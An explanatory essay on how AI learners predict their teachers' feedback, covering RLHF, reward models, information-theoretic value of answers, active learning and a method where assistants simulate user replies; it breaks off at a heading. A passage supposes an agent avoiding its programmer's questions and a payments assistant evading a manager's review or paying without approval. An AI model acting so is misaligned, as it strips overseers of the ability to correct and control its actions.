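# When a learner can predict its teacher's answer before asking

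## Learners, teachers and the three jobs of feedback

In AI, feedback is a person's response to something an AI system has done or proposes to do. Contractors read two drafts of a reply and mark the better one. Users correct mistakes, answer clarifying questions and approve a program's proposed actions. Sometimes another program responds in a person's place. Developers came to depend on this feedback when they turned language models, which at first only continued a text, into assistants that follow instructions, and they still depend on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the paid workers who help improve the company's models.

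An AI system in this position is a learner, and whoever supplies the answer is its teacher. The answer is valuable because it provides information about a target, such as what is true or what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, describes human feedback as partial and noisy observation of an underlying utility function, which gives every possible output a number for how desirable it is. Nobody sees this function directly, but people's reactions to the outputs they see provide some information about it.

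For example, an assistant might prepare payments for a small company. It reads the invoices, fills in the amount and the account, and sends each payment to a manager, who approves or rejects it. The target is whether the company ought to make the payment, which depends on whether it owes the money and whether the account belongs to the supplier. The answer is the manager's approval or rejection. After some months, the assistant gives a typical payment a 0.95 probability of approval before the manager has looked at it.

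### Informing, training and controlling

The manager's click can inform the assistant by changing its beliefs. If the manager rejects an invoice from a new supplier, that is evidence that the supplier is suspect, or that the manager wants to see a purchase order first. The evidence stays in the conversation or in a memory file and affects what the assistant does next. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this situation. The user has task information that the assistant can't access directly, such as requirements left out of the first request. Each of the user's replies depends on the conversation so far, the assistant's latest message and this hidden information, so each reply partly reveals the information to the assistant.

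Feedback can also be used to train the system, which means changing its parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The developer might collect a year of the manager's decisions and adjust the assistant until payments like the rejected ones become rare. This can work even if the assistant draws no conclusions from the rejections or has no access to them, because the training procedure makes the change, not the assistant.

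Feedback can also control an action by permitting or stopping it. This doesn't require changing the learner's beliefs or parameters, since a lock in the payment software is enough to stop a payment. Without a lock, control depends on the model's compliance, and current models comply in simple cases. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, included 268 valid episodes with a denial. No model took the denied action in any of them, a result statistically compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1.4%. Some models did make the mistake of asking again after they had received approval.

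People can also exercise control in advance. In the study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants considered eight things an assistant might do, including paying a necessary fee of under $40 to finish a task. For each, they chose whether to let the assistant do it automatically, have it ask first, or forbid it. Someone who chose the automatic option for the fee approved such payments before any assistant had proposed one.

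An answer has corrective power to the extent that it changes what the learner does when the two disagree. Feedback can do one of the three jobs without doing the others. A manager may stop a payment without making the assistant any less likely to propose the same one tomorrow. A rejection that arrives after the money has gone is too late to control that payment, but it may still improve later ones once a developer trains the assistant on it.

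### How ratings become training

The best-known way of training on human answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out its standard form at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, working with about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next the contractors ranked alternative outputs from the models. The researchers used these rankings, which covered some 33,000 prompts, to train a separate reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote replies to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them with no person involved, and the training procedure adjusted the language model's parameters to make higher-scoring replies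 more likely. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

A reward model is therefore a machine for predicting a teacher's answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets out the usual mathematics, the Bradley–Terry model of preference. Every output receives a score. If *d* is the score of output A minus the score of output B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

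P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a difference of about 2.94 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. Developers train the reward model by adjusting it to assign higher probabilities to the choices people made.

Lambert calls the reward model a proxy objective. RLHF pushes the language model towards a high *predicted* rating, which is not the same as a high rating from a person or a good output. RLHF is now only one of the methods developers use after a model's initial training on text. They still train models to imitate examples, and they also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The grader is whatever process scores the outputs, whether human or automated.

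### What it means to predict an answer

Reward models predict the judgement of raters in general. An assistant at work deals with one person, and it can predict that person's answer with the help of a user model, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines as "the set of inferences a language model makes about the user". The information needed for such inferences is often readily available. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues point out in *user awareness in frontier models* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, puts a logged-in user's e-mail address into the text the model reads. Models can also draw on memory files and settings, and can recognise some authors by writing style alone.

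Researchers can measure a user model even if it exists only implicitly, in a language model's internal activity. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave three small language models a conversation and then a set of multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as education and trust in AI. They recorded the probability each model placed on each option. These probabilities describe each model's beliefs about the user, which, as Holmov and colleagues stress, may be quite wrong.

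A learner can predict the answer when, before asking, it has a probability for every answer the teacher might give and one answer has most of the probability. The prediction is the distribution p(*a* | *h*, *q*), where *h* is everything the learner has seen so far, *q* is the question and *a* is a possible answer. For the payments, it is 0.95 on approval and 0.05 on rejection. Prediction is therefore a matter of degree. A single rejection does not refute a forecast of 0.95, but a long run of such payments of which the manager approved only 80 in 100 would. A forecast is well calibrated when its probabilities match the long-run frequencies.

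Forecasts of roughly this quality already exist for permission decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data they would let an AI agent share in a range of imaginary scenarios, and built a system to predict their decisions. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time on its high-confidence predictions. Without any record of a person's earlier decisions, it reached 66.9%, because people often made similar choices. The decisions had no real consequences for the participants, so real permission decisions may be harder or easier to predict.

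How predictable an answer is depends at least as much on the question as on the person, and in some settings predicting it takes no skill. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the tool's permission requests. A program that always guessed "approve" would be right 97% of the time without any information about the user or the command. When the tool presents a whole plan, users reject 39%, so the same guess would be wrong far more often.

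### Prediction error and teacher error

A predicted answer can go wrong in two ways. Prediction error is the gap between the answer the learner expects and the answer the teacher gives, as when the assistant expects the manager to approve a payment and the manager rejects it. Teacher error is the gap between the answer the teacher gives and the target, as when the manager approves a fraudster's invoice, just as the assistant expected.

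The reward models that developers use in place of people still make substantial errors in predicting what people prefer. *DualEval* (2026) compared two of them on pairs of outputs for which people had a clear favourite. A proprietary model picked the favourite in 87.5% of mathematics pairs and 73.9% of coding pairs. A public model did so in 70.8% and 57.3%. Random guessing would give 50%. The samples were small, with between 120 and 376 pairs for each subject.

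Teacher error is harder to measure, because someone has to know the target. In a test Anthropic arranged, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The experimenters therefore knew that the right answer was to refuse, but only 13.6% of the testers did. A forecast of "approve" would have been right for about six testers in seven and would never have revealed the danger. The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures in support of an automated check that it was about to make the default. Even with a generous allowance for both, the testers' error rate is high.

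Ratings of text often have no agreed target to check against, so researchers look at agreement instead. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), hired labelers comparing two summaries agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time and with one another about as often. When three labelers judged the same pair, their most common verdict matched the researchers' 77% of the time, up from 72% for single labelers. So some of the disagreement is individual noise, which more teachers can average out, but much of it is not. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that if the people who trained a model also evaluate it, a good result shows that the model fits their ratings, but not that the ratings "capture what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues similarly cautioned that their method aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a particular group,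 mostly their labelers and themselves.

Asking the manager immediately removes the prediction error about that payment, but a second question to the same manager does little to reduce teacher error because the false invoice still looks genuine.

A learner's forecast can also be well calibrated whether its teacher makes many mistakes or none. Suppose that 95 payments in 100 are sound. One manager checks every invoice and approves exactly those 95. Another approves 95 in 100 at random. The assistant's forecast of a 0.95 chance of approval is equally well calibrated for both. But the first manager makes no mistakes, while the second will on average approve 4.75 of the five unsound payments and reject 4.75 of the sound ones. The forecast also doesn't show what the assistant knows about the payment itself. The assistant may have seen the supplier's true account number, be certain that the invoice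 is false, and still be 95% sure that the manager will approve it. The probability that the manager approves a payment, the probability that the payment is sound and the probability that the manager judges it correctly are three separate quantities.

### What a forecast of 0.95 changes

For the informing job, the forecast means that an approval will change the assistant's beliefs only slightly, while a rejection may change them a great deal. Information theory can express both changes in bits. For training, the calculation need not include the assistant's forecast. A common procedure, which Zeng and colleagues use, scores each attempt at a task against the average of a group of attempts. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, and 19 of 20 versions of a payment are approved, each approved version is 0.05 above the average and the rejected one is 0.95 below it, whatever the assistant expected.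 The forecast can still affect training indirectly by shaping what the assistant submits, most obviously if the assistant has come to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards (reward-seeking). For control, the forecast does not replace the manager's decision as long as the assistant waits for the click. Waiting delays the 95 payments that the manager would have approved, but it lets the manager stop the other five. If the assistant pays without waiting because it expects approval, it avoids the delay, but the manager can no longer stop the payment.

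A learner that can predict its teacher's answer may also judge that it would do better not to hear it. The blog post *Cake, or death!* describes an agent that learns its values from its programmer, predicts what the programmer will say, and avoids asking because the answer would commit it to a goal that is harder to fulfil. A payments assistant that learns in a similar way could predict that a manager will reject a payment and find a way to avoid the manager's review. Whether it accepts the manager's decision when its own estimate differs is a question of deference. Developers have good reason to want accurate predictions of people's answers, because they save those people time and interruptions. But once the learner can predict a teacher's answer, what is that answer still worth as information and as a means of correction?

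## How much an expected answer tells the learner

A learner gets more information from an answer it thought was less likely. Information theory measures this as surprisal, −log₂ p(*a*), where p(*a*) is the probability the learner gave answer *a* beforehand. An answer with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. For the payments assistant that gives approval a probability of 0.95, the surprisal is 0.074 bits for an approval and 4.32 bits for a rejection.

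Entropy is the average surprisal, with each answer weighted by its probability. Here it is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or 0.286 bits. The entropy of a yes-or-no answer is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

Being surprised by an answer is not the same as learning about the target. For that, the relevant quantity is mutual information:

I(*T*; *A*) = H(*A*) − H(*A* | *T*)

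*T* is the target, such as whether a payment is sound, and *A* is the answer. H(*A*) is the entropy of the answer, and H(*A* | *T*) is the average entropy the answer would still have for someone who already knew the target. Subtracting H(*A* | *T*) from H(*A*) removes the part of the surprise that comes from the teacher's variability and leaves the mutual information. Since the subtracted part can't be negative, mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the answer. If the assistant forecasts the manager's click with probability 0.95, then by that forecast the click carries at most 0.286 bits about the payment on average, however good the manager is.

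Suppose the manager is right 90% of the time, for sound and unsound payments alike. Even to someone who knew whether a payment was sound, the manager's answer would have 0.469 bits of entropy. If the assistant starts out 50% sure that the payment is sound, the answer has 1 bit of entropy, so it provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the payment. An approval raises the assistant's confidence that the payment is sound to 90%, and a rejection lowers it to 10%.

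If the assistant starts out 95% sure that the payment is sound, it expects approval with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The entropy of the answer is now 0.584 bits, and the answer provides only about 0.115 bits of information about the payment, roughly a fifth of what it provided before, although the manager is just as accurate. An approval raises the assistant's confidence to 99.4%, and a rejection lowers it to 67.9%. Even after a rejection, the assistant is right to think the payment is probably sound, because a mistaken rejection of a sound payment (probability 0.095) is about twice as likely as a correct rejection of an unsound one (0.045).

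### Predictable teachers and uninformative teachers

An answer can carry no information for quite different reasons. The table compares five situations, all in bits.

| Teacher and learner | Entropy of the answer | Entropy given the target | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager never errs, and the assistant already knows whether the payment is sound | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The manager approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
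| The manager flips a coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The manager never errs, and the assistant is 95% sure the payment is sound | 0.286 | 0 | 0.286 |
| The manager approves 95% of payments at random | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |

An assistant that already knows the target can predict an infallible manager's answer, so the answer carries zero bits and the assistant loses nothing by not hearing it. The answers of a manager who approves everything are just as predictable and also carry zero bits, but the assistant may still be completely unsure about the payment, and no number of approvals will help. A manager who flips a coin is as unpredictable as a yes-or-no teacher can be and is equally useless. The last two rows describe the careful manager and the random one from the previous section. The assistant makes the same forecast for both, but all of the entropy in the careful manager's answers is information about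 the payment, and none of the entropy in the random manager's answers is.

*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) examines the same problem in programs that outline objects in images while a person corrects them. In one example, the person marks a pixel as background when the learner already knows it is. A crude forecast that spreads its probability over every possible batch of marks gives this response a surprisal of log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, even though the response adds nothing about the target. A forecast that uses the person's earlier marks could lower the surprisal, but the mark would be just as redundant.

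A teacher can also inform the learner when the label is predictable. In another of Sporring's examples, two possible targets agree about both of the pixels shown, so the learner can predict either label. The teacher follows a convention of marking one pixel if the first target is correct and the other if the second is. The choice of pixel then carries one bit of information and the label carries none. Sporring stresses that the learner must know the convention, and that people's real choices may not follow such a rule. Even so, an assistant may correctly predict that a manager will approve something without predicting the comment that comes with the approval.

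### Changes of mind the learner can expect

If the assistant expects an approval, why doesn't it raise its confidence in the payment straight away? It has already done so. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives this name to a consequence of the probability rules. For a hypothesis *H* and a possible observation *E*,

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) P(not *E*).

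The learner's present belief must equal the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. In the example above, 0.86 × 99.4% + 0.14 × 67.9% comes to 95%. A likely approval raises the assistant's confidence by about four points, and an unlikely rejection lowers it by about 27. Yudkowsky illustrates a violation with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The accusers treated both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. If either observation would raise the probability of guilt, that probability should have been higher before anyone looked.

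The rule holds whenever the learner's probabilities are coherent and the hypothesis is fixed. (Whether it also holds when the answers determine the learner's values is a question for later.) The average uses the learner's own probabilities for the answers, so if the manager rejects payments more often than the assistant expects, the assistant's confidence will drift downwards over many payments even though the rule holds.

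The reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced in 1984, concerns a person's own future opinions. Let Cr₀ be someone's degrees of belief today and Cr₁ their degrees of belief tomorrow. Then

Cr₀(*A* | Cr₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r*.

Under the reflection principle, if you suppose that tomorrow you will believe *A* to degree *r*, you should believe it to degree *r* today. This is more demanding than conservation of expected evidence, because it requires you to treat your future self as an expert. Briggs (2009) sorts the counterexamples into six types in *Distorted Reflection*. In one example, you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms, but knowing this gives you no reason to be 99% sure now.

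Briggs's repaired principle applies only to an agent that is certain it will receive true evidence and update by conditionalization. To conditionalize is to replace old probabilities with the old conditional probabilities given what has been learned. Briggs also assumes that the agent knows its own degrees of belief, accepts conditionalization as the right way to update, and will receive exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive pieces of evidence. Spohn (2023) also treats it as well known that reflection holds only under restrictions. Training on ratings may not meet Briggs's conditions. A developer can adjust a model's parameters until the model is confident of something false, and a model that foresees this has no reason to adopt the belief early.

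A teacher can take the place of the future self. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) considers a guru, an advisor whose judgement you trust completely. You should believe roughly what you expect the guru would believe if she also had your extra evidence. The assistant that has seen the supplier's true account number can be 95% sure that the manager will approve the false invoice, and also sure that the manager would reject it after seeing the number. Even if it treated the manager as a guru, the assistant should therefore believe that the invoice is false.

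### When an answer is worth having

Information is useful to a decision-maker only if it might change a decision. The value of information is the utility the learner expects if it decides after hearing the answer, minus the utility it expects if it decides now. Suppose that paying a sound invoice is worth 1, paying an unsound one is worth −1, and not paying is worth 0. An assistant that is 95% sure that an invoice is sound expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 from paying at once. If a manager who is right 90% of the time says no, the assistant's confidence falls to 67.9%, and paying still looks better than not paying. The manager's answer carries 0.115 bits of information, but it has no value if it only informs the assistant and doesn't bind it.

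Now suppose an unsound payment costs 10. Paying at once is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. If the assistant asks and pays only after an approval, it makes a sound payment with probability 0.855 and an unsound one with probability 0.005, which is worth 0.855 − 0.05 = 0.805. The answer is therefore worth 0.805 − 0.45 = 0.355. It carries the same number of bits as before because the probabilities haven't changed, but it now matters because a rejection would change what the assistant does.

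The value was zero in one case and positive in the other. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for an ideal reasoner with free access to the answer, it is never negative. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. In symbols, with *k* ranging over the possible answers and *a* over the available acts,

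Σₖ P(*k*) maxₐ EU(*a* | *k*) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(*k*) EU(*a* | *k*).

The left side is the expected utility of hearing the answer and then choosing, and the right side is that of choosing now. Ahmed and Salow explain the inequality in *Don't Look Now* with a government choosing a tax regime. If it can pick the best regime for each state, the total can't be lower than under the best single regime, since it could pick that regime everywhere. An agent that hears the answer first can likewise choose a different act for each answer, or do what it would have done without hearing it.

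The theorem is about expectations, so a particular answer may still mislead. It also assumes that the observation uses up nothing of value, which rules out a question that takes up a manager's time. Making the observation must not affect the events the acts depend on. The agent must update by conditionalization and maximize expected utility, and the possible answers must form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true. The off-switch theorem, about when a machine should let a person shut it down, uses the same inequality.

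These premises can fail in ways that make a free look harmful. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of 60 directions. At a glance you can tell its position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and because two of these are even, you become 67% confident that the position is even. Wherever the hand is, a glance makes you favour the wrong answer in this way. Suppose you can pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that returns a dollar if you win. If you look, you will buy the losing bet, and you know this in advance, so you should decide without looking. The problem arises because the possible glimpses overlap and you can't tell exactly which one you have had. Some epistemologists reject this description of what a glance reveals. An assistant avoids the problem when its teacher clicks "approve", but may not when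 it has to interpret a lukewarm "fine, I suppose".

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, shows that looking can itself be evidence. In his example, a reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she foresaw that you would look out of the window, or $2 in a white box if she foresaw that you wouldn't. The other box is empty. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you conclude that she foresaw it and take the black box, which by your earlier estimate is worth only 50 cents on average. Under causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by their effects, you should therefore not look. What you would see outside makes no difference. A learner could face similar problems if its overseer predicts when it will ask.

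Free answers are still harmless in ordinary cases, but the theorem allows their value to be exactly zero. An ideal reasoner assigns zero value to any answer it is already certain of.

### Surprise under a wrong forecast

So far, the quantities have all come from the learner's own probabilities. When the learner judges that an answer will carry almost no information, it may be wrong. Suppose the assistant forecasts approval at 95%, but the manager in fact approves only 80% of payments. The assistant expects 0.286 bits of surprisal per answer. The average it actually receives is

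0.8 × 0.074 + 0.2 × 4.32 = 0.924 bits.

This is the cross-entropy, the average surprisal when answers arrive with their true probabilities *p* but the learner scores them with its forecast *q*. The surprisal −log₂ *q*(*a*) equals −log₂ *p*(*a*) + log₂ (*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)). Averaging both sides over the true probabilities gives

H(*p*, *q*) = H(*p*) + D(*p* ‖ *q*).

H(*p*) is the entropy of the manager's actual answers, 0.722 bits. D(*p* ‖ *q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra surprisal that comes from using the wrong forecast. It is 0.202 bits here and would be zero only if the forecast were correct. Of the 0.637 bits the assistant receives beyond what it expected, 0.436 arise because the manager is harder to predict than the assistant assumed, and the other 0.202 arise because the forecast is wrong. If the assistant corrected its forecast to 80%, it would still receive 0.722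 bits per answer, but it would expect that amount.

If a learner's forecasts are correct, its surprisal in the long run matches what it expects, so a lasting excess means its model is wrong. Over 100 payments, the assistant expects five rejections and gets about twenty. If the forecast were correct and the payments independent, the chance of twenty or more rejections would be about one in ten million.

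The test doesn't catch every error. If the manager approves 95% of payments and the assistant forecasts 80%, the assistant expects 0.722 bits and receives 0.422, so here too little surprise is the sign of a wrong model. A learner that forecasts 50% expects 1 bit per answer and receives exactly that, even from a manager who approves everything, so it would have to count the approvals to notice its error. A learner that gives rejection a probability of zero expects no information, and its first rejection has infinite surprisal.

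Excess surprise also doesn't show whether the answers are good. Sporring splits the average surprisal into three parts: information about the target, variability in the teacher's responses that the target doesn't explain, and error in the forecast. Suppose that 20% of the payments are unsound and the manager rejects exactly those. Then the 0.924 bits consist of 0.722 bits of information about the payments and 0.202 bits of forecast error. If the manager instead rejects 20% at random, the forecast error is the same, but the 0.722 bits are noise. The two managers may approve and reject the same number of payments, so someone has to check the payments independently to tell them apart.

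### Choosing questions by expected information

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learner chooses which questions to ask. A common rule is to pick the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the mutual information between the answer and the quantity the learner wants to estimate. Sporring discusses a well-known version of this rule called BALD, which scores a question by the entropy of the learner's overall forecast minus the average entropy of its candidate models' separate forecasts. If every candidate model gives two possible answers equal odds, the answer's entropy is 1 bit but its BALD score is zero, so the learner doesn't ask that question. A learner that asked where it was least sure of the answer would ask it. In one medical-imaging project Sporring reviews, choosing cases by plain entropy sometimes did worse than choosing at random.

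How much an answer tells the learner also depends on the form of the question. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, tried richer questions for teaching a program whether words are positive or negative. Simulated annotators, built from people's ratings, either labelled one word, picked the most positive or most negative of four words and labelled it, or ranked four words and marked where the positive ones ended. To reach 75% accuracy, the program needed 1,310 single labels, 468 selections or 191 rankings. But people take longer to answer the richer questions. A study of real participants gave estimates of about 4.4 seconds for a label, 6.5 for a selection and 17.3 for a ranking. At those speeds, the program would need roughly 95 minutes of labelling, 51 of selecting or 55 of ranking. These savings depend on an assumed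 model of how people answer, which the program also uses to calculate how informative each question will be.

A fairly predictable answer can still be the best one to ask for if much else depends on it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions*, derive a formula for this in genetic screening, where a laboratory experiment takes the place of the teacher. Let *r* be the probability that the experiment finds the effect the researchers want. The learner's squared error on the untested candidates is expected to fall by *r*(1 − *r*) times the average squared difference between its predictions after a success and after a failure. Since *r*(1 − *r*) is 0.25 at *r* = 0.5 and 0.0475 at *r* = 0.95, the more predictable experiment is the better choice only if its average squared difference is more than about 5.3 times as large. Zhang and colleagues' full method, which learns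 from the results how to choose experiments instead of following a fixed rule, had an average rank of 1.63 among eleven methods on eight public datasets and came first on four.

All these methods use the learner's model to calculate the value of an answer before they have it. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that a wrong model therefore causes errors both in choosing the data and in drawing conclusions from them. For a model that doesn't match the truth under any parameter setting, they split the squared prediction error into three terms. The first is the gap between the truth and the best version of the model, which no amount of data can close. The second is the gap between that best version and the one the learner has reached. The third is an interaction that increases the total error when the two gaps point in the same direction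 and reduces it when they point in opposite directions.

Expected information gain ignores whether the chosen questions resemble the cases the learner will face later, and whether the answers will worsen its existing errors. Tang and colleagues add terms for both, and in their experiments the resulting rule led to better predictions than rules based on informativeness alone. Theoretical guarantees for active learning often avoid the problem by assuming that the learner's set of models includes the true answer probabilities. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) relaxes this assumption, but its error bound still requires the model's misfit to be no larger than the learner's target accuracy.

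An ordinary error in a single probability could get the payments assistant into this kind of trouble. Suppose it can ask the manager about only a few payments a day. It expects to learn no more than 0.286 bits from asking about a routine payment, so it asks about new suppliers, where it is closer to 50% sure of the answer. If the manager would in fact reject 20% of the routine payments, the assistant is underestimating how much it would learn from those questions, and it never receives the extra surprisal that would reveal its mistake because it doesn't ask them. Asking a few questions chosen at random, however little the assistant expects to learn from them, would give it a chance to discover the error.

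## Using a predicted answer in place of a real one

Asking a question takes up the teacher's time. If the payments assistant can predict what the manager will say, it could act on that prediction instead of asking.

Developers already do something like this when they train a model with RLHF. A reward model learns to predict people's rankings of outputs, then scores new outputs in their place. People could hardly keep up with the scoring, because the outputs change as training changes the parameters of the model being trained, and each new output needs a score.

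Simulated users can also replace real ones in training on conversations. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask better questions about the picture a user wants. A second language model, which had a full description of the picture, played the user. Training could run for 300 rounds of 256 conversations, or 76,800 conversations. When the researchers tested the assistant with people, a conversation typically took about seven minutes. At that speed, 76,800 conversations would take people about 9,000 hours.

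In both cases the developer substitutes the predicted answer for the real one. An assistant can also do this while working for someone, by relying on its own prediction of the user's reply. Collaborative Theory of Mind (CToM) is a method for training an assistant to do that.

### Collaborative Theory of Mind, step by step

Zeng and colleagues start from the work a flawed draft creates for the user, who has to read it, notice the problem and use a turn to explain it. The assistant could often have foreseen the complaint from the conversation so far, for example if it overlooked a format the user had already asked for.

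At each turn, the assistant writes a short plan and chooses one of three actions. If it asks, it sends a clarifying question and waits for the real reply. If it commits, it submits the last draft the user saw as its final answer. If it drafts, it enters a loop that the user doesn't see:

1. The assistant writes a draft.
2. It writes the reply it expects from the user, in the user's voice.
3. A fixed set of word rules labels the predicted reply as satisfied or unsatisfied. A question mark or a word such as "wrong" or "instead" counts as unsatisfied.
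4. If the label is unsatisfied, the assistant writes a new draft with the earlier drafts and predicted replies in view. It shows the user a draft once it predicts satisfaction or has made three revisions.

To train the predictions, the researchers need to know how the user would have replied to every draft, including the ones the assistant discarded. For the draft it showed, they use the simulated user's actual reply. For each discarded draft, they collect a counterfactual reply after the conversation, which is what the simulated user would have said if it had seen that draft. Training then makes the assistant more likely to predict these replies. This part of the method depends on simulation because a real user is unlikely to agree to review every discarded draft.

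A second training signal rewards success at the task and subtracts a small penalty for the user's effort. It comes from GRPO, which scores each attempt against the average of its group. Zeng and colleagues cap the prediction signal at half the strength of the GRPO signal, so that learning to predict the user doesn't crowd out learning the task.

The researchers compared CToM with plain GRPO on the same 8-billion-parameter model. CToM solved 79.6% of competition mathematics problems, and GRPO solved 74.1%. In coding, CToM's programs passed 51.1% of tests, compared with 48.9% for GRPO's. In writing, CToM's documents overlapped slightly more with the ones the users had in mind. A version with the same hidden loop but no training in prediction reached 77.8% in mathematics, so prediction training accounts for about a third of the gain there. In coding and writing, this version did little or no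 better than plain GRPO. Several of these differences are close to the statistical error, which is about 1.7 points in mathematics and 3 in coding, but prediction training raised the score in all six comparisons the researchers made. Prediction training also reduced the number of replies the user had to write by 8% in coding, 17% in writing and only about 2% in mathematics.

An automated judge scored the predictions 42 to 47 out of 100 for how well they anticipated the substance of the real replies, compared with 30 to 33 without prediction training. Imperfect predictions can still help because a wrong one does fairly little harm. If the assistant wrongly predicts a complaint, it writes another draft; if it wrongly predicts satisfaction, the user sees the flawed draft and can still object.

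Asking more often did not improve the assistant's scores. After training, it never asked questions in mathematics and rarely did in coding, but questions made up a third of its actions in writing, where the opening request leaves most of the document unspecified. Zeng and colleagues then added a bonus for spreading its choices more evenly over the three actions. Questions rose to 22% of actions in mathematics, 21% in coding and 46% in writing, while scores fell by 7.1, 2.1 and 0.3 points respectively. Only the fall in mathematics is clearly larger than the statistical error. The bonus rewarded variety regardless of whether the questions were good, so the experiment is evidence only against asking more often for its own sake.

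The same language model simulated all the users in both training and testing, so the assistant may have learned to predict that model's habits rather than people's. The assistant used its predictions only to improve drafts, never to decide whether a question was worth asking. Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step.

### What a prediction can't supply

The assistant works out its prediction from *h*, everything it has seen so far. The user's real reply also depends on things the assistant hasn't seen. If *Â* is the predicted answer and *T* the target, then

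I(*T*; *Â* | *h*) = 0.

A learner that already has *h* gains no further information about the target from its own prediction. CToM can still improve a draft because language models don't make full use of the information they already have. Predicting the user's complaint may help the assistant find a requirement it missed earlier in the conversation.

A learner loses nothing by using a predicted answer in place of the real one if it needs the answer only as information and no answer the teacher might plausibly give would change what it does. The second condition holds when the prediction is certain and correct. It also holds when the prediction is rough but every plausible answer leads to the same action.

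The second condition fails when the teacher has facts that the learner lacks and needs. M R and colleagues measured how much guessing can achieve in that case. They removed up to 15 details from a description of a photograph and counted how many the assistant recovered. The untrained assistant recovered 14.8% of them without asking anything and 27.7% when it asked one question for each missing detail. Training raised the second figure to 78.2% but did not improve the assistant's guesses, of which 13.6% were then right. In the study with 76 people, the trained assistant produced pictures closer to the target, and people answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture instead of 4.90. The questions were longer, though, so the conversations contained more words, even if they took less time.

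Models may also fail to notice that they are guessing. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could ask a simulated colleague. In April 2026, four leading models solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to judge for themselves whether to ask. Often they made a confident assumption and carried on. The researchers had excluded tasks that a model could solve by a lucky guess, so guessing should succeed more often in ordinary work.

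Unfamiliar cases cause a different problem, because the learner may not recognise them as unfamiliar. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) uses the term "unknown unknowns" for cases in which a model is highly confident and wrong, such as when an image classifier labels a white dog as a cat. Similarly, the payments assistant may give a new kind of invoice a 0.99 probability of approval only because it looks like the old kind.

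A teacher can also change their mind. If the manager stopped trusting a supplier this morning, a forecast based on last year's clicks will be out of date, and only a new answer would reveal the change. The participants in M R and colleagues' study could look at a fixed target picture throughout, but the researchers caution that people who delegate real work may have uncertain or changing preferences. They also suggest that questions may lead people to examine what they want. Until asked, such a person may have no settled answer for the learner to predict.

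Finally, some decisions need more from the teacher than information. M R and colleagues argue that questions support authorship because they let the user make choices that the assistant would otherwise have made. An assistant might correctly predict which ending a writer would choose for a story, but if it doesn't ask, the writer hasn't chosen one. Similarly, if company rules require a manager to approve a payment, a 0.999 probability that the manager would approve does not satisfy them, and no one has taken responsibility for the payment.

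### The threshold for asking

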